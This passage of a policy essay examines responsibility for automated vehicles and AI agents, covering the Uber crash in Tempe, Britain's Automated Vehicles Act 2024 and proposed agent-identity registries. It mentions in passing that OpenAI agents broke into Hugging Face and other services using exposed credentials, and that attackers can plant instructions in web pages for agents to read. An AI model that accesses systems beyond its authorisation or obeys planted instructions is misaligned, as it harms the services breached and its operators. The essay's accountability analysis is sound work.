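The comparison is much less useful for deciding on the freeway ban. It covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and freeway service was available in only some of its cities. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car enters a construction zone without hitting anyone. A company can have an excellent average record and still have one fault that could kill several road workers in a single night. The ban addresses that fault while keeping most of any safety benefit the city service provides.

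Partial suspension also has drawbacks. Some passengers will now take freeway trips with a human driver, and others will take longer routes through streets with more pedestrians. It also depends on the DMV correctly identifying where the fault lies. The DMV's evidence on construction zones came from freeways, but a car that tries to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280 might misread an officer's signals on a city street too. The DMV should seek evidence on that before treating the city service as unaffected.

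Operators of other AI agents can do the same if they have separated the agent's permissions in advance. After the glove orders, the wholesaler could have withdrawn its agent's permission to place orders but let it keep comparing prices, while a buyer made the purchases until someone found the cause of the false stock figure. If a single login grants both permissions, the wholesaler can only leave the agent running or shut it down.

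## From the Uber crash in Tempe to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts most of the responsibility for a self-driving car on companies and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives. Its main provisions are not yet in force.

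### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo XC90, so it was both provider and operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

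| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
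| 1.2 | 43 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The software discarded its record of an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which it assumed were standing still. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this and trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

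Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The safety driver got no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether within its limits. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently, even though hitting someone at a lower speed does less harm.

The pause was a bad design choice, but the seconds before it probably mattered more. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph.

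The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found in a track test with a dummy that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed down substantially. Uber later resolved the conflict between the systems by moving its radars to another frequency, and kept both on.

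### The safety driver and her supervisors

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed she had not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

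Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Finding that many through infrequent checks should have prompted Uber to check everyone. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

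About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. After the change, the driver recorded them on a tablet as well as watching the road. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. People monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails, an effect researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB reviewed the research and found that "humans are very poor at this task".

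### One conviction

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission to test.

In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No manager or engineer faced charges. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

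Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. The company restarted in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. If the driver looked away for several seconds, an automatic monitor now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had fixed much of what went wrong before the criminal case against Vasquez began.

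### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who helped coin the term "liability sponge", developed a related idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

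Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Uber's staff disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second crew member and designed the software to wait for Vasquez to act in an emergency. They gave her a job that people are known to do badly and barely checked whether she was doing it, yet she was the only person a court punished.

But Vasquez had more control than the idea implies. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake, she knew the rule on phone use, and she had trained for pedestrians crossing in the wrong place. She was watching television when her job was to monitor the road, which is much harder to excuse than a pilot misreading a confusing alarm.

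Elish's defenders can reply that the distraction was predictable. If a company employs hundreds of people to watch a car that almost never needs them, some will pick up their phones. This is a good argument for holding Uber responsible too, but it doesn't clear Vasquez, because both can be at fault for the same death. The concept of the moral crumple zone is more useful here for criticising the failure to charge anyone else than for defending Vasquez, who was convicted.

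The idea also does little to help divide the blame. Vasquez controlled whether she watched the road, while her managers controlled how long she had to do it alone, what backup she had and whether anyone checked on her. A fair division would reflect what each of them controlled, and would probably put more blame on the managers than the courts did.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour well enough. If a machine learns from experience, its maker and its user may be unable to do either. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

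Tempe is a poor example of such a gap. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels that the software gave Herzberg, but people had decided how it would respond when labels changed. They also chose not to have it account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, to delay braking and to use only one safety driver. The NTSB held that a system under development will misidentify things and that its developer should plan for this. Uber could be held responsible for failing to guard against a known kind of error even if it had not foreseen this instance.

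The harder problem was that the decisions were spread across the company. Whoever designed the braking pause relied on an alert driver, and whoever removed the second crew member relied on the tablet to make the job easier. Each choice had a technical or commercial reason, but Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to consider them together. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. An organisation can largely solve it by giving one person the job of assessing the decisions together, so it is easier to solve than Matthias's responsibility gap.

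Matthias's argument is stronger for newer driving systems that learn the whole task, from camera image to steering, because they may contain no braking rule that anyone chose. Their makers still decide when the failure rate is low enough for release, and can answer for that decision. But if a rare crash happens after careful testing, there might be nobody who deserves blame. The law can still settle in advance who must explain the crash, fix the fault and pay, which is roughly what the British Act does.

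### Who answers under the British Act

Under section 3, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle for automated use only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. Section 2 sets the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), link authorisation to a change in legal responsibility for what the vehicle does.

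Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test (section 6). According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this will probably be the manufacturer or developer in most cases, so the role broadly matches that of a provider. The company must be of good repute and financially sound. A public register will record which company is responsible for each authorisation (section 10), so an injured pedestrian could look it up.

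Journeys with nobody in charge will also need a *licensed operator*. Under section 12, this company will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Where two companies are involved, the Act therefore separates responsibility for a fault in the driving software from responsibility for failing to help a stranded car, though one event could involve both.

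Some cars will drive themselves only while someone who could take control sits in the driving seat. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*. Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives, including its use of signals and lights. It does not cover the person's own condition, so being drunk would still be an offence.

The car may issue a "transition demand" asking the user-in-charge to take over. Under section 7, the person must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must respond safely if they don't. Once that time runs out, the immunity generally ends (section 48). The immunity also doesn't cover a badly parked car that the person has left, an unpaid toll, or a person who tampers with the system to use it where it isn't authorised.

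These rules avoid much of what went wrong in Tempe, because they don't make anyone responsible for watching a machine that rarely fails. The weak point is the handover, because if regulators allow too little time to take over, a person who has been reading for an hour could become liable for a situation that the software couldn't handle. Section 48 gives some protection, because the immunity continues if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond.

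### The nominated individual

Section 15 allows regulations to require each company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the safety information it must give the government. This duty is much narrower than that of a senior manager in British finance, who answers for a whole part of the business. The nominated individual has no stated power to stop a car.

Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the transport secretary false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety information it must provide. Section 20 makes it an offence not to comply with formal demands for information or interviews. Under section 26, the nominated individual is also guilty of the company's offence unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. The maximum prison sentence is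 two years under section 20 and five under section 24.

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if the false or missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. It applies to a "person" who has committed certain section 24 offences, so its wording could cover the nominated individual as well as the company. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it (section 27).

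A nominated individual could become a moral crumple zone. Suppose a developer nominates a compliance officer who signs the safety file but never meets the engineers. If the engineers leave a known fault out of the file, the officer has to prove diligence, while an executive who never asked about the fault may not have connived in anything. The consent rule helps only if the officer understands the risk and is free to refuse. Ministers' regulations should require the nominated individual to be senior enough to see test results and delay a submission.

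### Sanctions and suspension

The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation if a car commits a traffic infraction, stops passing the self-driving test or breaches a requirement (section 8). An infraction is anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving. The secretary can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while officials enquire, but that suspension must end when the enquiry does unless they need a little longer to act on what they found.

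The company normally receives notice and can respond before a suspension. In urgent cases, the transport secretary can suspend first but must then consider the company's response as soon as reasonably practicable. The company can appeal to a tribunal, which is more independent than California's first hearing. The Act does not expressly let the tribunal lift the suspension while it considers the appeal.

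The transport secretary can lift a suspension at any time (section 9). Like the EU's AI Act and California's rules, the Act does not specify how much evidence a restart requires. A company could still have to show that its cars pass the self-driving test, but the Act does not require a new test or outside evidence before they return.

Three kinds of notice can follow a breach or an infraction:

- A compliance notice orders the company to take steps that make a repeat less likely (section 34).
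- A redress notice orders it to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users (section 35).
- A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine, which can grow daily while a breach of the rules continues (section 36).

Redress for "annoyance" is unusually generous to affected persons. A shopkeeper whose street was blocked by a stalled driverless taxi might get redress without suing, though only the transport secretary can issue the notice requiring it. The government must set the maximum fine in regulations and may tie it to turnover. That option matters because a fine that is large for a start-up would do little to deter a company the size of Alphabet.

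### Inspectors who do not assign blame

Section 60 of the Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors of automated vehicle incidents. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, and establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose" (section 61). They can investigate near misses as well as crashes. They can demand information, order people to leave evidence untouched, and search premises, usually with a warrant. Anyone who obstructs them can be imprisoned for up to two years (section 66). METR and Redwood, by contrast, needed an invitation from OpenAI.

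The case for investigating without blame is that engineers are more likely to admit mistakes when the investigator isn't trying to punish them, and that a criminal case can stop at the first person who clearly broke a rule. The NTSB investigates without blame, and its report on Tempe covered the braking pause, the disabled Volvo system and the missing second crew member as well as Vasquez's phone. It also made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal road safety regulator.

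Such reports can still influence who gets blamed. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, which readers could easily take for a ranking of fault. British inspectors may also make findings from which people could infer blame, as long as they express no opinion on it (section 68).

How freely people talk to investigators will depend on how their answers can be used. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil claims for damages. In Britain, inspectors and those they share information with commit an offence if they disclose it without authority, but the Act leaves the rules on its use in court to regulations (sections 68 and 73). An engineer who might be prosecuted under section 24 would want to see those regulations before speaking.

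The inspectors are also less independent than the NTSB. They are civil servants, and they report to the transport secretary, who authorised the vehicle. They may publish information about their investigations, but the Act does not require them to publish a full report. An inspector who concluded that the government should never have authorised a car would be criticising the minister who appointed them. Regulations could reduce this problem by requiring publication and a formal reply to each recommendation.

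### What is in force in December 2026

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but under section 99 almost all of it comes into force only when ministers make regulations. The official text labels Part 1, which covers authorisation, companies' duties and sanctions, "Prospective", meaning not yet in force. *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024), the official text of Part 2, has the same label, so the user-in-charge does not yet have immunity.

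Ministers also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles (section 2). That statement was still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK, a transport technology association, commented on it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Britain is therefore very unlikely to have authorised a car under the Act by December. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. Many details of how the Act works, including the nominated individual's role, depend on regulations.

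Passenger services have a separate permit scheme in Part 5, which also covers trials. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, and the law treats six weeks of silence as consent (section 85). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for consent in London, including road danger, accessibility and how the cars deal with emergency services.

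### The Tempe crash under the Act

If the same crash happened in Britain with the Act fully in force, responsibility for it would depend on whether the car was still a test vehicle.

| Who | Test car with a safety driver | Authorised car with a user-in-charge | Authorised car with nobody in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driving seat | Faces ordinary driving offences | Immune for the way the car drives, unless an exception applies | No such person |
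| Developer | No duties as a self-driving entity | Faces suspension, notices and fines, and prosecution over false or missing safety information | The same |
| Licensed operator | None | None | Answers for detecting and responding to problems |
| Nominated individual | None | Answers for the developer's safety information, if regulations require it | The same, and possibly another for the operator |
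| No-blame inspectors | Cannot use their powers | Can investigate | Can investigate |

The first column most closely matches what happened, and the Act would change very little. Uber's car was not an authorised vehicle. It was also not travelling "autonomously" as section 1 defines the word, because Vasquez was there to watch the road and intervene. She would have had no immunity. In Britain, causing death by careless driving carries up to five years in prison, and causing death by dangerous driving up to life. Prosecutors could consider charging Uber with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part.

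A crash like Tempe's could therefore still end with only the safety driver convicted and no investigation by the new inspectors. This is a serious gap because developers test their least reliable software with safety drivers. Extending the inspectors' powers to trials on public roads would partly close the gap without changing anyone's criminal liability.

If the car had been authorised and Vasquez had been its user-in-charge, she would almost certainly have been immune, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, far too late to count as a proper transition demand. Section 50 lets ministers settle the separate question of whether she could lawfully watch television. The developer would face a suspension, an order to fix the software and a fine.

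Software that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk should have failed the self-driving test, so the car should not have been authorised. If the developer had hidden that fault, it could be guilty under section 25, and its nominated individual would have to prove diligence. But if the developer had disclosed the fault and officials had authorised the car anyway, neither section 24 nor section 25 would apply, because these offences punish companies for misleading the government about safety, not for dangerous designs they have honestly described. Much therefore depends on whether officials understand what companies disclose.

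With nobody in the car, the licensed operator's remote staff could hardly have prevented a collision that developed in under six seconds. The developer would still be responsible for the software, and the operator for the response afterwards, such as calling an ambulance and keeping the car still. The operator's duties would have mattered more in San Francisco, where the Cruise car drove on with a woman underneath it.

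Herzberg's family could get compensation more easily if the car had been authorised. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the new Act amends, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The family would not have to prove which software fault or which manager caused the accident. A court could still reduce the payment if it found Herzberg partly responsible.

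## Linking each agent to a person who answers for it

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, an injured pedestrian will be able to look up which company answers for a self-driving car. Someone harmed by an AI agent usually has less information, perhaps a login, an email address or the address of a rented server. An *agent identifier* is a credential that links an agent to whoever deployed it. A US senator and the Estonian government have both proposed registers that would support such a link. Even a perfect register would only identify who deployed the agent, and other law would have to settle whether that person or company must answer for the harm.

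### One line in a log

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent had worked through the login of a buyer called Joan Marsh. The supplier's record of the first glove order might look like this:

`01:04 | user: jmarsh | gloves, 40 cartons | £2,400 | accepted`

The entry is accurate but incomplete, since Marsh was asleep when the agent placed the order. An investigator who relied on it would start by questioning her. If she had also placed an order by hand that evening, the log would not distinguish her order from the agent's.

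| Question | Entry under Marsh's login | Entry under the agent's own identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what placed the order? | jmarsh | Purchasing agent, with its software version |
| For which company? | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |
| Who gave it authority? | Blank | J. Marsh, with the date |
| Within what limits? | Blank | £2,500 an order, approved suppliers only |
| Did another agent pass on the task? | Blank | No |

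A shared login also makes the agent harder to stop, because blocking the login locks Marsh out too. It probably also gives the agent access to systems it doesn't need. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* describes the Estonian plan as a way for software to act for people without borrowing all their credentials, rights and data.

Tracing an order to the person responsible takes more steps when agents delegate to other agents. If the purchasing agent asked another company's agent to find cheap gloves, and that agent passed the ordering to a third, the supplier would deal only with the third. To trace the order back to the wholesaler, the supplier would need records from two companies it had never heard of.

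A rented server's network address leads to the hosting company, which knows who pays for the server but may not know what the customer is running on it. Hugging Face had the address of an OpenAI server, and the two companies made the connection because OpenAI was already in touch, whereas an operator with something to hide would have stayed silent.

### How an agent identifier works

In August 2026, 25 people from AI companies, universities, industry and regulatory and standards bodies met to work on this problem. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the design that came out of the workshop. Applied to the wholesaler, and with some detail from ordinary digital security, it would work roughly as follows:

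1. The wholesaler proves its identity to an independent registry and registers the agent.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, this shows that somebody is responsible without showing the public who it is.
3. The registry also stores a profile of the agent. It covers the underlying model and its test results, the provider, the wholesaler's identity, what the agent may do and who approved that.
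4. The wholesaler gives the agent a digitally signed credential that states its limits and expiry time. Any change to the credential makes the signature invalid.
5. The supplier decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile before accepting a large order.
6. If something goes wrong, the wholesaler revokes the credential and the registry marks it as invalid.
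7. A supplier that has suffered harm asks for the wholesaler's identity, which a neutral third party holds and releases through a legal process.

Revoking a credential stops an agent's orders only once the supplier learns of the revocation. A supplier that checks the registry at every order will refuse the next one, but a supplier that relies on the credential's expiry time will keep accepting orders until then. The glove orders came about six minutes apart, so at most two more could have gone through after the wholesaler revoked a ten-minute credential, whereas a 24-hour credential could have let the agent keep ordering all night.

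Software also raises the question of what an identifier should refer to. Hadfield and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, and that some agents may exist for only 20 milliseconds. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifying each instance, such as a single chat session, and attaching information about the wider system it belongs to. An aircraft's registration similarly leads to both that aircraft and what is known about every aircraft of its model. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues treated identifying an agent and binding it to a legal person as separate functions. A registry could identify an agent reliably and still fail to bind it to the right legal person, for example by accepting a false company name.

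The workshop's design has two weaknesses for someone like the supplier's dispatcher. First, it traces an agent to a "legal person", which can be a company, so the registry should also hold the name of someone who can stop the agent. Second, a legal process is far too slow for a problem at two in the morning. The registry could easily fix this by forwarding urgent messages to the named person without revealing who it is.

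Standards for much of this exist, though mostly for people and ordinary software. The digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe pseudonymous identifiers that differ for each service a person uses, so that two services can't use them to match their records on that person. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to agents inside organisations. Senator Mark Warner's bill would give NIST a larger role, having it identify or develop standards for limited and revocable delegation, real-time revocation and auditable records of what agents do, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

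### Warner's AI AGENT Act

Warner published a draft of the bill in June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the AI Kill Switch bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) is mainly about competition. The bill would let people choose an agent to shop, post or manage their accounts on large online platforms, and stop those platforms from favouring their own agents. In return, whoever offers or operates such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The June draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would not cover a small glove supplier's website.

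The draft requires the FTC to make sure that an agent's request on behalf of a user is "verifiable", and directs NIST to work on verifying agents' identities. It has no clause requiring providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop reported that it would require this. The FTC and NIST provisions might produce such a link, but that would depend on rules that have not been written.

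The draft is stronger on withdrawing permission. A user could revoke an agent's authority, and the FTC would have to set up a way to tell the platform promptly. A platform could shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud or whose provider had not registered. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, which would cut off all of that provider's agents, including ones that had done nothing wrong.

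A platform that denies access on security grounds must explain why to the agent's provider and report the denial to the FTC. The provider then has 14 days to meet the platform's standards, and the platform can keep the agent locked out until the provider shows that it has met them. Most laws on AI systems lack a restart rule this clear, but this one may leave a platform judging a competitor's product. The provider can appeal to the FTC.

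Two clauses would make tracing harder. Agents must keep real-time records of their actions, except those the user tells them to delete, so a fraudster could order the evidence destroyed. Providers may also register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate them. The draft doesn't clearly bar their agents from operating in the meantime. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, but it could do that only after someone had evaluated them.

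The rule on sub-agents is better. An agent may not pass its authority to another company's system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the same duties to the user then apply to the second system. This rule would have kept the three-agent glove purchase traceable, at least if the wholesaler had been a consumer on a large platform.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* objects that the conditions for the scheme are not yet in place. The draft's timetable supports the objection, since platforms would have to publish documentation for their agent interfaces within 120 days, while NIST would have 180 days to settle the standards.

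### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes" on 17 June. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says that a person or company should be able to limit an agent to viewing data, to preparing a document, or to spending up to a set amount. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, describes the plan as a modest extension of the systems Estonians already use to prove their identity and act for one another, and rejects the suggestion in some news coverage that Estonia would give software legal rights.

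The plan has since narrowed. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), citing the public broadcaster ERR, reports that companies could not register agents at first, and each individual could register only one. A shared register would let the authorities check whom an agent acts for. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*), but that does not make it law.

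| | AI AGENT Act | Estonia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what goes on the register | Companies that offer or operate agents, and individuals who run their own | One agent code for each individual at first |
| Link to a person | Requests must be verifiable; details left to the FTC and NIST | The code leads directly to an individual |
| Limits on the agent | The user sets the scope; the FTC can set terms for sensitive areas | The June plan called for limits on data, tasks and spending |
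| Main sanction | Deregistration and FTC penalties, counted per affected user | Not clear from the published outline |
| Status in early December 2026 | In a Senate committee | Approved by the cabinet |

Estonia's code links agents to people more directly, but it starts with household agents, which have caused the least trouble. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare's statistics portal belonged to a company. The gradual start is still defensible, because a mistake in a register of household agents does less damage than one in a register that every business depends on.

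The experts ERR consulted warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its aims. A code can show that an agent acts for Joan Marsh, but it can't by itself show that she authorised this purchase. The supplier would also need her signed limits.

### Privacy, evasion and stolen identities

If every pharmacy, bank and travel site checks the same identifier, whoever runs a central register of agents could track which services a person's agent uses. Using a different identifier for each service reduces this risk, as does keeping the owner's name with a separate body. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that ordinary people may face more demands to prove that they are not agents. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would also require people who run an agent for their own use to register, because it counts them as providers.

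Evasion is a bigger problem, since a criminal won't register. An agent can also avoid the system by using a person's browser and login, which makes it look like an ordinary customer to a website. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that S. 5051 does not address this case. The bill is written as if agents will connect to websites through a separate channel from human users.

Identifiers will therefore be most useful where a service can refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one. Banks and companies that rent out AI chips are good places to start, because an agent needs money and computing power to do much harm, and both already check their customers. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules there may push agents towards cryptocurrencies. They suggest that developers train models not to use cryptocurrency without explicit human instruction, but this would do little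 to stop an agent whose owner gives that instruction.

A stolen identifier can be worse than a missing one because it points to an innocent person. OpenAI's agents got into several services with credentials they had found exposed online. If those had been agent credentials, the registry would have named their rightful owners. Short expiry times and narrow limits reduce what a thief can do, but the registry entry still only shows who registered the agent, and someone else may have controlled it at the time. An attacker can also manipulate an agent without stealing its credential, by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Investigators should use the entry to decide whom to call first, and check the logs for evidence before they assign blame.

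### The defence that the AI did it

Once investigators have found the operator, the operator may argue that the agent acted on its own. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The argument was already weak before the California law. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information given by its website's chatbot, and said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A broader criticism, published on AIhub, is that treating software's independence as moral agency helps people deflect responsibility. The California law at least spares claimants from having to litigate the point.

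It doesn't automatically make anybody liable. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The second argument could bring back much of the old defence, since a developer may say that no one could have predicted what a model would do. That would be hard to argue about the gloves, because Singapore's guidance for companies uses a made-up stock figure as its example of what can go wrong.

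Britain has no equivalent statute and relies on existing law. On 30 October, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents (those that act for consumers) and how the four regulators will work together. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026). Regulators can use a statement like this to tell firms that the rules already cover them, but they can't use it to fill a gap in those rules.

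Some gaps seem likely where several companies supply parts of one agent. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor" that follows the controller's instructions. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that the data protection regulator finds it difficult to tell controllers from processors when different firms supply the model, the surrounding software, the tools and the data. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that an earlier DRCF paper called agents that coordinate work with little human approval largely theoretical. That description is out of date now that hundreds of OpenAI agents have attacked Hugging Face together.

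The courts may cope better than this suggests. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior English lawyers and judges, concluded in July that English private law can generally deal with harm from AI (Freshfields (2026)). Its statement does not bind judges, but they are likely to take it seriously.

### Why agency law fits software poorly

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for an employer. It is hard to apply to AI agents because it assumes that the agent is a person. A human agent agrees to act for the employer, owes it loyalty and can be sued. If a buyer orders goods without authority and the employer isn't bound, the supplier can claim against the buyer, but an AI agent has no money to pay such a claim. Employers also answer for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but software owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly speaking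 it commits no wrong that the employer could answer for.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time. On this view, the wholesaler is bound by all thirty glove orders, as if it had sent them itself.

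This is clear and protects suppliers, but it leaves out a useful part of agency law. A supplier can't normally hold an employer to a deal if it knew, or should have known, that the buyer had no authority to make it. The glove supplier couldn't have known, because nobody had told it about any limits. If the agent's profile had shown a limit of £10,000 a night, the fifth order would have exceeded it by taking the total to £12,000, and a supplier that could easily have checked would have had a poor claim to payment. Publishing an agent's limits with its identifier could therefore make a rule about authority workable for software.

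No US statute yet settles who answers for an agent's actions. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that S. 5051 leaves open when an agent binds its user, and who loses money when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. Its example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that results in a much more expensive room than the user expected. The June draft would postpone the question by setting up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses from agents' mistakes.

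Another option is to make the agent a legal person that can own money and be sued. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed companies that humans own and agents run, and Delaware has considered something similar. Hadfield and colleagues see possible benefits for trade, but warn that owners could use such a company to avoid liability. The warning seems right to us only if the company is allowed to operate without assets, since a supplier could then trace the agent and win its case but collect nothing. Any such law would therefore need to require insurance or capital in proportion to what the agent can do.

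### The remaining gap for developers

Tracing usually leads to the operator, whose account, login or card the agent used. The company that developed the underlying model is less directly linked to the agent's actions. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for these developers. California's law removes one of their defences, but a claimant still has to prove negligence or find another basis for the claim. S. 5051 holds a provider responsible for a pattern of violations by its agents, but the June draft defines a provider as whoever operates or offers the agent, so a company that only supplies the model would seem not to be covered.

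The main argument for closing the gap is that the developer can fix faults that operators can only work around. Suppose a fault in one model costs thirty operators £20,000 each, and the developer could remove it for £100,000. The total loss is £600,000, so the repair is worth making, but no single operator would pay for it and the developer loses nothing by leaving the fault alone. Operators could in theory recover their losses by contract, but a small wholesaler accepts the developer's standard terms, and the glove supplier has no contract with the developer.

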